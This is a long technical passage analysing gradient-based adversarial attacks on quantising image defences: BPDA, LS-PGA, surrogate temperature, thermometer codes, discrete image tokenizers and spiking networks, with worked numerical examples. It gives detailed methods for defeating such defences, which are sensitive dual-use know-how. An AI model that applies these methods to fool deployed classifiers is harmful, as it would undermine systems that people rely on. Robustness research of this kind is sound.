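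The finished image is close to one with randomly chosen codes. If the network responds roughly linearly, the 46% of pixels on the less harmful code cancel most of the effect of the 54% on the more harmful one. The remaining effect is about 8% of a complete attack's, equivalent to moving every pixel value by 0.0025 in the harmful direction, which is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image. Such small changes can still add up over 3,072 values, which may be how LS-PGA fooled an unprotected network on nearly half the images.

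A larger step would have made a big difference:

| Step size η | Largest change in the gap over 7 steps | Two-code pixels ending on the more harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 1 | 14 | nearly 100% |

With a step size of 0.01, LS-PGA would need about 116 steps to put 95% of these pixels on the more harmful code. That size would have been reasonable for ordinary PGD, where seven steps can move a pixel by 0.07, more than twice the budget. It may have been carried over from pixel values to logits, which vary on a much larger scale.

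The experiments may not have used this step size, even though both the workshop and conference versions report it. Buckman and colleagues remark that LS-PGA and DGA are equivalent when each takes a single step. That is true only if one step is large enough to outweigh the starting logits, and a step of 0.01 changes the code of about 0.6% of pixels. They also found LS-PGA stronger than DGA, which is surprising if LS-PGA barely altered its random starting point. The adversarially trained network also kept 30% accuracy against BPDA, which seems high for a network trained on nearly random codes.

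The small step is still the most plausible explanation for why LS-PGA left 50% accuracy where BPDA left none. Rerunning LS-PGA with a step of 1 would test this directly.

### Temperature and the annealing test

The conference paper is inconsistent about the temperature, T. In the text, Buckman and colleagues say that T decays exponentially during the attack, which would make the weighted averages more like real codes. But their Algorithm 3 multiplies T by 1.2 at each step, which would make the averages less like real codes. The text and the algorithm would agree if the factor of 1.2 was meant for 1/T. Whether T rises or falls, it changes by a factor of 3.6 over seven steps and nearly 1,500 over 40.

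Whether T rises or falls matters less than these factors suggest. Lowering T makes a pixel's gradient larger or smaller, but LS-PGA uses only the sign, so each logit still moves by 0.01. T does not affect the final choice either, because the code with the highest logit has the highest weight at any temperature. For the pixel at 0.40, the code with five ones has a weight after seven steps of 0.66 if T stays at 1, 0.55 if T rises to 3.6, and 0.91 if T falls to 0.28. The attack chooses that code in all three cases. Temperature can change the outcome only by changing the averages at which the network computes its gradients enough to flip the signs of some gradients.

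Buckman and colleagues tested annealing, the gradual change in T, on MNIST. Accuracy under attack was 93.74% with annealing and 93.75% without, a difference of one image in 10,000.

This is weak evidence about whether temperature matters when an attacker optimises on a smooth version. With the printed step size, 40 steps can change the gap between two logits by at most 0.8, whereas the average starting gap is 1.13. Many pixels would therefore keep their starting code regardless of T. The test also used a network on which both versions of the attack failed for almost 94% of images, which left little room for a difference to show. A more informative test would use a larger step on CIFAR-10, where BPDA has found many more adversarial examples.

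Annealing might also explain why running more than 40 steps made no difference on MNIST. If T starts at 1 and is divided by 1.2 at each step, then by about step 25 the smaller of two typical weights rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient for that pair of logits then vanishes, and further steps have no effect. A stalled attack would therefore produce the same flat curve as one that had found every adversarial example it could.

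### The smooth version on both passes

Using the clipped ramp on both passes worked far less well than BPDA, though Athalye and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it. Using the approximation on both passes didn't work at all against PixelDefend, a defence that uses a generative model to clean up each image.

The ramp approximates a thermometer code poorly. With 16 levels, the hard code for a pixel at 0.40 has six ones. The ramp replaces them with 0.34, 0.28, 0.21, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to about 1.1 instead of 6. Even for a pure white pixel, the ramp's total is only half the hard code's. A network that receives such inputs may misclassify the image before the attack has changed anything, in which case its gradients are of little use for fooling the real defence, a problem that BPDA avoids.

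LS-PGA also ran a smooth version on both passes, but its version was much better. On CIFAR-10, at most one bit per pixel had a value between 0 and 1, and that was the bit the attacker could flip. LS-PGA's gradient for the pixel at 0.40 depends on that bit alone. BPDA's gradient sums the gradients for the first six bits, although five of them cannot change within the budget.

BPDA was the stronger attack despite this cruder gradient. It could change every pixel by the full perturbation budget, and Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until each converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. If LS-PGA did use the printed step size, how far each attack could move the pixels mattered more here than how accurate its gradients were.

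The thermometer results therefore don't show that BPDA is better in general than optimising on a smooth version. One of the both-pass attacks used a surrogate far from the real code, and the other probably used steps that were far too small. Neither group tried a both-pass attack with nearly hard bits and enough movement to change them.

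## Why examples found on the smooth version fool the hard one

Zheng and colleagues' sigmoid defence lost more than half its accuracy under attack to images made on the bare network. The usual explanation for this kind of transfer rests on three claims:

1. Both versions use the same network with the same weights, so an input that harms one should harm the other.
2. The smooth version rises where the hard one rises, so both agree on which direction does harm.
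3. A pixel that crosses a threshold gets the whole new code, however narrowly it crosses.

All three can fail. Simple arithmetic is enough to show when the third does.

### A hundred pixels and two codes

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.2 and uses the weighted average from Chen and colleagues with α = 5. For two codes, this average is s(x) = σ(5(2x − 1)). The network adds up the values it receives for 100 pixels and chooses the wrong class if the sum exceeds a cutoff. The rest of the image is fixed and determines the cutoff.

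| Each pixel moves | Smooth value | Smooth gain per pixel | Hard gain per pixel | Smooth gain, 100 pixels | Hard gain, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.46 | 1.0 | 46 | 100 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.22 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Suppose the cutoff in the first attack is 50. The attack raises the sum from 27 to 73 on the smooth version, which fools it, and from 0 to 100 on the hard version. Its effect on the sum more than doubles on transfer because the smooth version gives each pixel only part of the step that the quantiser gives it in full.

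With a cutoff of 20, the second attack fools the smooth version by raising its sum from 5 to 27, but the hard sum stays at 0. A sharper surrogate would shrink this gain of 22. A better attack on these pixels would not fool the hard version either, because a pixel at 0.2 cannot reach 0.5 with a budget of 0.2.

Most images contain both kinds of pixel. If 30 of the 100 pixels start at 0.4 and the other 70 at 0.2, the total gain is about 29 on the smooth version and 30 on the hard one. If more than 30 pixels cross the threshold, the attack has a larger effect on the hard version than on the smooth one. Moving the 70 pixels that don't cross leaves the others free to move just as far, because each pixel has its own limit. Under a limit on total Euclidean distortion, moving them would leave less distortion for the pixels that can cross.

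The two totals are also nearly equal if pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the attacker raises each by up to 0.2. On the hard version, the pixels between 0.3 and 0.5 (a fifth of them) gain 1.0 each and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is 0.2, compared with 0.19 on the smooth version. The same happens with 3-bit rounding at ε = 0.031. About 22% of evenly spread values cross a threshold when they move in the harmful direction, and each of them gains 1/7, so the average gain is 0.031, exactly what the attacker would have gained without rounding.

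For a network that responds linearly, rounding concentrates the attack on fewer pixels without weakening it on average. This is more reliable in images with more pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 evenly spread values, about 667 would cross a rounding threshold, give or take 23 if they crossed independently. The number varies more in real images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The averaging fails if most pixels lie far from every threshold, as in black-and-white images of digits.

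Chen and colleagues provide a rough check on how much rounding protects a network. They attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network using BPDA at ε = 2/255, a budget that could change the 3-bit code of only 11% of evenly spread values. Accuracy under attack was 9.12% with rounding, compared with 4.20% under PGD without it. Retraining the network on rounded images raised accuracy with rounding to 28.13%. Rounding therefore gave some protection, but much less than the 11% figure might suggest.

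### The same network at two different inputs

The two versions share a network, but the smooth version feeds it s(x′) and the real defence feeds it q(x′), so they may classify even the unaltered image differently. For example, if the 100 pixels start at 0.4 and the cutoff is 20, the smooth sum is 27 before the attack begins, so the smooth version misclassifies an image that the real defence classifies correctly. *TRS* (2021), a theoretical and experimental study of transfer between models, therefore counts an example as transferring only if both models classify the original image correctly.

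How far apart can s(x′) and q(x′) be before the example stops working? Let M(z) be the network's margin for the wrong class when it receives z: the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The network is wrong when M(z) is positive. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between two inputs:

|M(z) − M(z′)| ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖

L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. (Earlier formulas used the same letter for the loss.) Putting in the two inputs gives

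M(q(x′)) ≥ M(s(x′)) − L · ‖s(x′) − q(x′)‖

The right-hand side is positive, and the example therefore transfers, whenever

M(s(x′)) > L · ‖s(x′) − q(x′)‖

In the 100-pixel example, the margin is the sum minus the cutoff. It changes fastest when all the pixels change together, so L is √100 = 10 for Euclidean distance. Both attacks leave every pixel's smooth value 0.269 away from its hard code, which gives a Euclidean distance of 10 × 0.269 = 2.69. The condition therefore requires a smooth margin above 10 × 2.69 = 26.9.

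| Each pixel moves | Cutoff | Margin on the smooth version | Condition | Margin on the hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 33.1 | met | 60 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 23.1 | not met | 50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 80 | −6.9 | not met | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 6.9 | not met | −20 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because with a cutoff of 50 the example transfers without meeting it. The distance between s(x′) and q(x′) is the same in every row, but the difference adds 26.9 to the margin in the first attack and subtracts 26.9 in the second. A condition that uses only the distance has to allow for the worse case. With a cutoff of 80, the attack fails on the smooth version but succeeds on the real defence, so an attacker should also test examples that fail on the smooth version.

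In high dimensions the condition usually requires a much larger margin than transfer needs. One example is a linear network with 3,072 weights, all of size m, defended by 3-bit rounding and attacked with the identity as surrogate. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between −1/14 and 1/14, their typical size is 0.041, which gives a total distance of about 2.3. L is m√3,072, or about 55m, so the condition requires a margin of about 127m. An attack at ε = 0.031 can add at most about 95m, so an image that starts out correctly classified can never meet the condition.

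Rounding typically affects such an image far less than the bound allows. Each rounding error is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, so the errors mostly cancel, typically changing the margin by about 2.3m. The bound is larger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, because it assumes every error works against the attacker. It is exact when they all do, as in the second 100-pixel attack. For a deep network the bound is even looser, because L has to cover the steepest change anywhere in the input space.

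An attacker does not need to compute L, because they can test an example on the real defence. But the condition suggests continuing to optimise after the smooth version first gives the wrong answer. With a cutoff of 40, the first attack fools the smooth version once the pixels reach 0.46. If the attacker stops there, every pixel still rounds to 0 and the example fails against the real defence, but at 0.6 it succeeds comfortably. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) likewise maximised the model's confidence in the wrong class instead of seeking the smallest change, because high-confidence examples are known to transfer better.

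A large margin helps only if the network behaves similarly at nearby inputs. Chen and colleagues seem to assume that it does not in their intuitive argument for why harmful codes usually lie within reach. They suppose that an ordinarily trained network divides the neighbourhood of an image into tiny regions with different labels. A quantiser that preserves accuracy must keep many distinct outputs in that neighbourhood, so at least one of them probably has the wrong label.

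Frequent transfer suggests that the wrongly labelled regions are wide, at least in the directions that gradient attacks follow. This fits the largely linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. Tiny regions may explain why adversarial examples exist, but if the regions were tiny, s(x′) and q(x′) would often fall in unrelated ones, and a wrong label at s(x′) would be weak evidence of a wrong label at q(x′).

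### Agreement on direction

Raising a pixel's value never lowers its output under rounding or the usual surrogates. If the network responds linearly and the attacker moves each pixel in the direction that helps the attack, rounding will erase some of these changes but won't reverse any.

*Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-linear Classification* (2020) applies the same intuition to training: a surrogate for a rising step function should rise too. Yin, Lyu and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* that this isn't enough. They analysed a small network whose hidden units output 0 or 1, and compared three rising surrogates: the identity, a ramp that is flat below 0, and a ramp that is flat both below 0 and above 1. With either ramp, the loss always fell if the training steps were small enough.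 With the identity, training could fail near certain local minima because the substitute gradient did not vanish there.

The proof averages over unlimited random data, which smooths out the steps and gives the loss a true gradient to compare against. An attack on a single image has no such gradient. But a related problem arises with thermometer codes when BPDA uses the clipped ramp. For the earlier pixel at 0.40 with 16 levels, suppose the loss has a gradient of −1 for the sixth bit, the only one the attacker can flip, and +0.5 for each of the first five. Switching the sixth bit off would raise the loss, but BPDA adds up all six gradients, gets +1.5 and moves the pixel up, which leaves its code unchanged.

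The two versions can also disagree because the network's own gradient differs between s(x) and q(x). In the earlier one-pixel example, it was −1.24 at 0.398 and +1.86 at 0.429. Demontis and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement between separately trained models. They approximate the loss as linear and limit the attacker's Euclidean distortion. The loss gained by transfer, divided by the loss a white-box attack would gain, is then the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. If the cosine is 1, the transferred attack raises the target's loss as much as a white-box attack would, and if it is negative, the transferred attack lowers that loss.

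This result does not apply directly to a quantising defence. The gradient of f(q(x)) is zero, so the cosine is undefined and the predicted white-box gain is zero. The attacker's whole gain comes from the jumps between codes, which a linear approximation misses.

The idea still works at the network's input, where one can compare the gradient at s(x) with the gradient at q(x). If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the two differ by at most β‖s(x) − q(x)‖. As long as this is smaller than g, the length of the gradient at s(x), the angle between them is at most

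arcsin(β‖s(x) − q(x)‖ / g)

The cosine is then positive, so the gradients point in broadly the same direction. In the one-pixel example, β is 100 and the distance is 0.031, so the gradient can change by up to 3.1. That is more than its length of 1.24, and its sign does flip.

*TRS* proves a lower bound on how often targeted attacks transfer, of the form C − k√(1 − S), where S is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients. The bound weakens as the smoothness constant β grows, and it requires both models to have a finite β, which a quantising defence does not. The paper also notes that two models without smooth losses can have nearly identical decision boundaries even if their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. A quantising defence is an extreme case, because it has no gradient direction between thresholds, yet its boundary may lie close to that of the smooth version.

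Smoothness also makes the search easier. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) argues that a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks within the attacker's budget. Demontis and colleagues write that an attack on an irregular surrogate can end on a narrow peak that the target lacks. But smoothing the quantiser does not smooth the network behind it, so narrow peaks like the earlier one at z = 0.38 remain.

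### Codebooks without an order

Grey levels run from dark to light, so "up" means the same thing on the smooth and hard versions. The codes in a learned codebook are usually vectors with no such order. An encoder network turns the image into feature vectors, and the quantiser replaces each vector h with its nearest code. The surrogate can leave h unchanged or replace it with a weighted average of the codes, like the one used for pixels. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes this average for vectors.

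Choosing the nearest code does preserve a weak form of order. If a feature vector moves from h to h′, then

(h′ − h) · (q(h′) − q(h)) ≥ 0

This follows because each vector is at least as close to its own code as to the other's. The code can therefore never move directly opposite to the feature vector, but it can move at nearly a right angle to it, which is enough to turn a gain into a loss.

Suppose the codebook contains (0, 0) and (−0.5, 1), and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate. Because the attacker controls the features only through the pixels, they may be unable to raise the first coordinate without also changing the second. If the feature vector moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1), the loss rises by 0.1 on a surrogate that replaces quantisation with the identity. The real defence maps (0.1, 1) to the nearest code, (−0.5, 1), so its loss falls by 0.5.

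The attack is more reliable when it moves the feature vector farther. If no feature vector lies farther than r from its nearest code, the change in the code differs from the change in the feature vector by at most 2r. So when a vector moves much farther than 2r, its code must move in roughly the same direction. This may not help the attacker if the next network uses only the code's index and looks up its own vector for that index, because two codes that are neighbours in the codebook could then have unrelated effects.

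Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues tested attacks on codebooks of this kind in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026). A discrete image tokenizer turns an image into a short sequence of codes, which other networks use as input. Their main attack pushes the feature vectors as far as possible from their original values and measures the distance before quantisation, so it doesn't need the codebook. They also tried quantising the original vectors, the altered vectors or both before measuring the distance, but the attack was strongest in nearly all cases when neither was quantised.

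Attacks changed the codes more easily than they fooled the model. On two sizes of FuseLIP, a model that combines images and text, even the failed attacks changed an average of 125 of the 128 codes on one size and 126 on the other. In the two-code example, changing that share of pixels in the harmful direction would be almost the strongest attack possible. With vector codes, however, the number of changed codes is a poor guide to whether the classifier will fail.

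An attack that also uses the classifier's gradient has a direction to aim for. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran such an attack through the whole model, using the straight-through estimator at the quantiser. At ε = 2/255, it reduced FuseLIP's accuracy on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, from 93.6% to 2.6%. The attack therefore worked despite the codebook's lack of order. The estimator's substitute gradient may be wrong for many individual codes but right often enough across all 128 for the attack to succeed.

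## What the temperature changes

A cold surrogate (low T, high α) gives nearly the same output as the quantiser but is almost flat away from the thresholds. A warm surrogate has a useful slope over a wider range, but its outputs to the network include values that the quantiser never produces. How much this matters depends on where the attack uses the surrogate and how it turns gradients into steps.

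### Closeness and slope

The two-code surrogate from earlier, s(x) = σ(α(2x − 1)), lets us calculate the trade-off exactly. The results in this subsection come from applying calculus to that formula, not from a published paper.

Let m be a pixel's distance from the threshold at 0.5, and e the gap between the smooth output and the hard one. Below the threshold the hard output is 0, so s = e. Above it the hard output is 1, so s = 1 − e. The slope of s is 2α · s(1 − s), which is the same on both sides:

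e = 1 / (1 + exp(2αm))

slope = 2α · e(1 − e)

For a given α, the slope is therefore small wherever the gap is small. Each cell below gives the gap followed by the slope.

| Distance m | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.475; 2.49 | 0.450; 4.95 | 0.119; 21.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.378; 2.35 | 0.269; 3.93 | 0.00005; 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.269; 1.97 | 0.119; 2.10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹; 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.2 | 0.119; 1.05 | 0.018; 0.35 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸; 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
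| 0.4 | 0.018; 0.18 | 0.0003; 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵; 4 × 10⁻³³ |

At a fixed distance m, raising α first increases the slope and then reduces it. The slope can also be written as (α/2) / cosh²(αm). Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

αm · tanh(αm) = 1/2, so α ≈ 0.77/m

For a pixel at distance m from the threshold, the surrogate's slope is steepest when the sharpness α is about 0.77/m. The slope is then 0.22/m, and the gap between the surrogate and the quantiser is about 0.18 whatever the value of m. A pixel 0.1 from the threshold has its steepest slope at α = 7.7, and a pixel 0.01 away at α = 77. No single α is best for a whole image, because its pixels lie at different distances from the threshold.

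A pixel can cross the threshold only if it starts within the budget ε. The farthest pixels that can still cross have their steepest slope at α = 0.77/ε, which is about 2.6 for ε = 0.3 and 25 for ε = 0.031. (The staircase of sigmoids has no factor of 2 in its formula, so it needs an α twice as large for the same sharpness.)

### Temperature in BPDA

The steepest slope is not necessarily the best for an attack. On rounded pixels, BPDA with sign steps does not depend on the size of the slope, so two attacks with the same starting point and step size produce the same images at α = 5 and α = 20.

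This fails when the computer rounds the slope to zero. Above the threshold, a sigmoid's output s becomes exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once e falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which happens when 2αm exceeds 17.3. Code that computes the slope from s(1 − s) then returns 0. Below the threshold, s is a tiny number that the computer can still store, so the slope stays nonzero until 2αm is roughly 100. At α = 100, a pixel at 0.6 therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero, while a pixel at 0.4 still gets a gradient with a usable sign.

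A pixel that can cross a threshold is always within 2ε of it, so keeping α below about 4.3/ε prevents stalling. That limit is about 14 for ε = 0.3 and 140 for ε = 0.031. In a sweep of α for BPDA with sign steps on rounded pixels, robust accuracy should stay the same until pixels start to stall, then rise even though the defence has not changed.

Temperature matters again when the attack uses the size of the gradient. Under a limit on Euclidean distortion, an attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, so pixels with steeper slopes move farther. If two pixels have the same network gradient but one is 0.01 from the threshold and the other 0.1 away, their slopes at α = 5 are 2.49 and 1.97, so they move by similar amounts. At α = 100 the nearer pixel gets practically the whole step. It needs less distortion to cross, but its slope stays large just past the threshold, so the attack may waste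 distortion by pushing it farther than necessary.

Momentum has a similar effect because it adds earlier gradients to the current one before the attack takes the sign. Suppose the network's gradient for a pixel is +1 when the pixel is 0.01 from the threshold and −2 when it is 0.05 away. At α = 5, the weighted sum is 2.49 − 4.70 = −2.2, so the pixel moves down. At α = 100, the first gradient outweighs the second and the sum is about +21, so the pixel moves up.

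With thermometer codes, even plain sign steps depend on the temperature, because several bits contribute to each pixel's gradient. In the earlier example of a pixel at 0.40 with 16 levels, five unreachable bits outweighed the sixth, the only one the attacker could flip, under the clipped ramp. Using one sigmoid per bit, σ(α(x − j/16)), gives more weight to bits whose thresholds are close to the pixel's value. At α = 10 the five unreachable bits still narrowly outweigh the sixth. Above about α = 11 the sixth bit outweighs them, and the pixel moves down towards that bit's threshold at 0.375.

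Vector codebooks behave similarly. When the surrogate is a weighted average with a low temperature, the two nearest codes dominate and the gradient moves the feature vector towards or away from one neighbour. At a higher temperature, many other codes also influence the gradient, including some that no change within the budget can produce.

### Temperature on both passes

When the surrogate also runs forward, temperature changes the point at which the attack evaluates the network. This matters even with sign steps.

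If the surrogate is too warm, it rewards changes that disappear on rounding. In the 100-pixel example, some pixels moved from 0.4 to 0.6 and crossed the threshold, while others moved from 0.2 to 0.4 and did not. Their gains per pixel depend on α as follows:

| α | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
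| Hard quantiser | 1 | 0 |

At α = 1, a change that leaves the code the same counts almost as much as one that flips it. At α = 20, such a change counts for almost nothing, and the surrogate still has a slope of about 0.7 at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold.

If the surrogate is very cold, s(x) is almost equal to q(x), so the network's gradient is almost the same as BPDA's. With sign steps, the two attacks then usually move in the same direction until the surrogate's slope rounds to zero and the search stops. Cooling the surrogate also brings back BPDA's weakness, which is that the gradient at the current code may point away from a more harmful code next to it.

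The earlier pixel at 0.37, under 3-bit rounding, shows both failures. Its loss was 50(z − 0.41)², and the attacker needed to push it down across the threshold at 0.357. With the staircase of sigmoids on both passes, the first step depends on α:

| α | Value the network receives | First step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.468 | up (wrong) |
| 10 | 0.372 | down (right) |
| 100 | 0.398 | down (right) |
| 200 | 0.418 | up (wrong) |

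The attack moves in the right direction when α is between about 3.5 and 148. Below that range, the surrogate blurs all eight grey levels together and turns a fairly dark pixel into a mid-grey. Above it, the surrogate's output is close to the real code of 0.429, where the loss slopes the other way. The limits depend on the loss, so an attacker cannot calculate them in advance for a real network, but can run the attack at several temperatures and test every result on the real defence.

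### Annealing

Annealing starts with a warm surrogate and gradually cools it. The warm phase gives pixels far from a threshold a usable gradient, and the cold phase removes gains that the quantiser would erase. The rule α ≈ 0.77/m supports this order for pixels moving towards a threshold, since the best sharpness rises as they get closer.

One risk is cooling too early. A pixel that is still 0.2 from the threshold when α reaches 100 has a slope of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. An attack that uses the size of the gradient will hardly move that pixel again. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign will move it for longer, but the pixel can still stall once the slope rounds to zero.

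The warm phase can also move a pixel in the wrong direction. Starting at α = 1, the pixel at 0.37 moves up until it reaches its limit of 0.401. If the attacker then jumps to α = 100, the network receives 0.427 and the gradient still points up, so the pixel stays at 0.401. An attack that used α = 100 throughout would have moved the pixel down and succeeded. Slower cooling can correct the error, because at 0.401 the gradient points down for α between about 6 and 40, and the pixel can turn back if the schedule includes enough steps in that range.

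The temperature schedule therefore has to suit the step size as well as the distances. With LS-PGA's published settings, the temperature changed far faster than the logits could.

### Low temperature with random codes

Gumbel-softmax adds a further cost to cooling, because its gradients become noisier. Jang and colleagues described this trade-off for training, and two equally likely codes are enough to put numbers on it. Let u be the log of the ratio between the two codes' probabilities. The difference between two Gumbel random numbers follows a logistic distribution, so the weight of the second code is

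y = σ((u + ν)/T)

where ν is logistic noise. The exact rate at which the second code's probability rises with u is 0.25. A sample estimates this rate as y(1 − y)/T, with these results:

| T | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.075 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.59 | about 23 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 2.0 | about 260 |

The last column gives the number of samples needed for their average to have a standard deviation of half its mean. At T = 1, one sample is enough, but the estimate is a third too low on average. At T = 0.01, the estimate is right on average, but about 97% of samples are below 0.1 and a few are as high as 25.

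The bias at T = 1 is harmless in this example because every estimate is positive. The bias can be worse for a real network, because the loss may curve between the two codes, making the gradient at a blend of them differ from the effect of switching from one to the other. The noise can also be worse, because the attack draws random codes for thousands of pixels at once and each pixel's gradient depends on the codes drawn for the others. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging more samples, but each sample takes another forward and backward pass.

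### Measurements on rounded pixels

Chen and colleagues used α = 10 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, but α = 0.1 for colour images. On the same pixel scale, the colour surrogate would be a hundred times warmer, but the scales probably differ. They give the MNIST budget as 0.3, which fits pixel values from 0 to 1, and the CIFAR-10 budgets as 2 and 8, which fit values from 0 to 255. If the α for colour images also uses the larger scale, it equals 0.1 × 255 = 25.5 on the smaller one, and the colour surrogate is the colder of the two. On a scale from 0 to 1, α = 0.1 would make the surrogate for 3-bit rounding almost flat, turning black into 0.49 and white into 0.51.

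An α of 25.5 makes the slope steepest for pixels about 0.030 from a threshold, close to the larger CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The MNIST setting of 10 makes it steepest for pixels 0.077 away, well within the budget of 0.3. If the attack took sign steps, neither setting should have affected the results for ordinary rounding, because Chen and colleagues used the surrogate only on the backward pass. The choice of α could have affected their results for codebooks of whole colours.

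The soft-quantisation network of Zheng and colleagues allows a rough comparison on both passes. Its sigmoid staircase has a sharpness between 1,000 and 25,500, depending on the dataset, so running PGD straight through it amounts to using a very cold surrogate. Besides the CIFAR-10 results given earlier, there are MNIST and ImageNet results for both this attack and the identity.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, PGD through the staircase | Accuracy, PGD with the identity |
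|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.49% | 87.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.01% | 34.43% |
| ImageNet (top-1) | 4/255 | 32.58% | 22.58% |

The identity approximates the defence far less closely, yet it found more adversarial examples on all three datasets. A faithful surrogate is of little use if its slope is effectively zero for most pixels. The comparison does not show how moderate temperatures would perform, however, and the identity is not a high-temperature version of the staircase, which flattens to a constant as α falls to 0.

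Zheng and colleagues also tried sharpness values of 255, 25,500 and 2,550,000 for the defence on CIFAR-10, retraining the network each time and always attacking with the identity. The network with the highest value was slightly less robust than the one at 25,500, which they took as weak evidence that near-infinite gradients make training unstable. The quantiser itself can hardly explain the difference, because at either setting a pixel one grey level from a threshold already gets essentially the full code.

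Neither paper reports a controlled sweep in which the attacker varies only the surrogate's temperature and measures transfer to a fixed quantising defence. Such a sweep would be most informative if the attacker used the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes, because temperature can then change the direction of a sign step even for rounded pixels.

### Evidence from spiking networks

Spiking neural networks provide more direct evidence about the backward pass. A spiking neuron adds its inputs to a running total, called the membrane potential, and outputs 1 when the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each neuron is therefore a one-bit quantiser, and the network has many layers of them running over several time steps. Attackers usually keep the real neurons on the forward pass and use a surrogate only for their slopes, which amounts to applying BPDA to every neuron. A pixel's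 gradient is then a sum over many paths through the network, each weighted by the slopes along it, so the temperature affects the gradient's sign as well as its size.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) varies the width of a rectangular surrogate, which has a constant slope near the threshold and zero slope elsewhere. A wider rectangle corresponds to a higher temperature. The paper tests a single-step attack at ε = 8/255 on six CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with a different surrogate. The attack succeeded on 21% to 29% of images at a width of 0.5, 45% to 61% at a width of 1, and 51% to 73% at a width of 2. The widest rectangle had the highest success rate on all six networks, including one trained with a width of 0.5. Since 2 was the largest width tested, the results don't show where a rectangle becomes too wide.

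The same paper proposes setting the width from the spread of the membrane potentials. The surrogate's slope is a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the potentials, centred slightly above the threshold. On a network trained with a rectangular surrogate of width 1, the single-step attack succeeded on 79.56% of images with the bell curve and 52.36% with the rectangle. With PGD, the success rates were 100% and 99.81%. PGD's repeated steps made up for the poorer surrogate on this undefended network, but not on an adversarially trained one, where PGD succeeded on 62.16% of images with the bell curve and 28.23% with the surrogate from training.

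Shape matters as well as width. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, kept the forward pass unchanged and swapped seven surrogates on the backward pass. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Against one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, it succeeded on 94.6% of images with an arctangent surrogate and only 17.4% with a "fast sigmoid". (The text of the paper misprints the first figure as 64.6%.)

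Width alone cannot explain this gap. According to the printed formulas, the arctangent's slope falls to half its peak at a distance of 0.32 from the threshold, and the fast sigmoid's at 0.73. The ordinary sigmoid is wider than both, at 1.76, yet it succeeded on 78.8% of images. The ranking also changed on a different CIFAR-10 network, where the fast sigmoid reached 83.0% and the ordinary sigmoid 64.3%.

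Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, give each neuron its own sharpness at each time step. They measure how far the gradient has vanished by the area under the surrogate's slope within the neuron's distance from its threshold, on both sides. This area runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 − 2e, where e is again the gap between the smooth and hard outputs. Limiting it to a chosen value A therefore keeps the gap from becoming too small. For their arctangent surrogate, the resulting sharpness is

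α = 2 tan(πA/2) / (π · average distance)

Like the rule α ≈ 0.77/m, this makes the sharpness inversely proportional to distance. Wang and colleagues update the average as the attack runs and lower α for neurons whose distance fluctuates. Some neurons end up with much sharper surrogates than others.

The chosen values of A suggest that how closely the surrogate follows the real neurons matters as well as its slope. At a given distance, the arctangent's slope is steepest at A = 0.5. The supplement to the 2026 conference version reports a search for the best A between 0.82 and 0.90. Before the correction for fluctuating neurons, the surrogate in that range is 3.4 to 6.3 times as sharp as at A = 0.5. If the best values do lie in that range, the attack benefits from giving up some slope for a closer match.

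On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD succeeded on 83.97% of images with the adaptive surrogate and 72.37% with the standard surrogate method. An optimiser that Wang and colleagues designed for inaccurate gradients raised the adaptive surrogate's success rate to 88.16%. They also swept a single fixed α for the whole network and report that the adaptive rule beat even the best fixed value. This sweep is the closest of these experiments to a controlled temperature sweep, but it changes only the backward pass and concerns quantisers inside the network. The number of steps also complicates such comparisons, because the adaptive attack's loss began to level off only at around 1,000 iterations. A shorter test may therefore partly measure how quickly each surrogate works.

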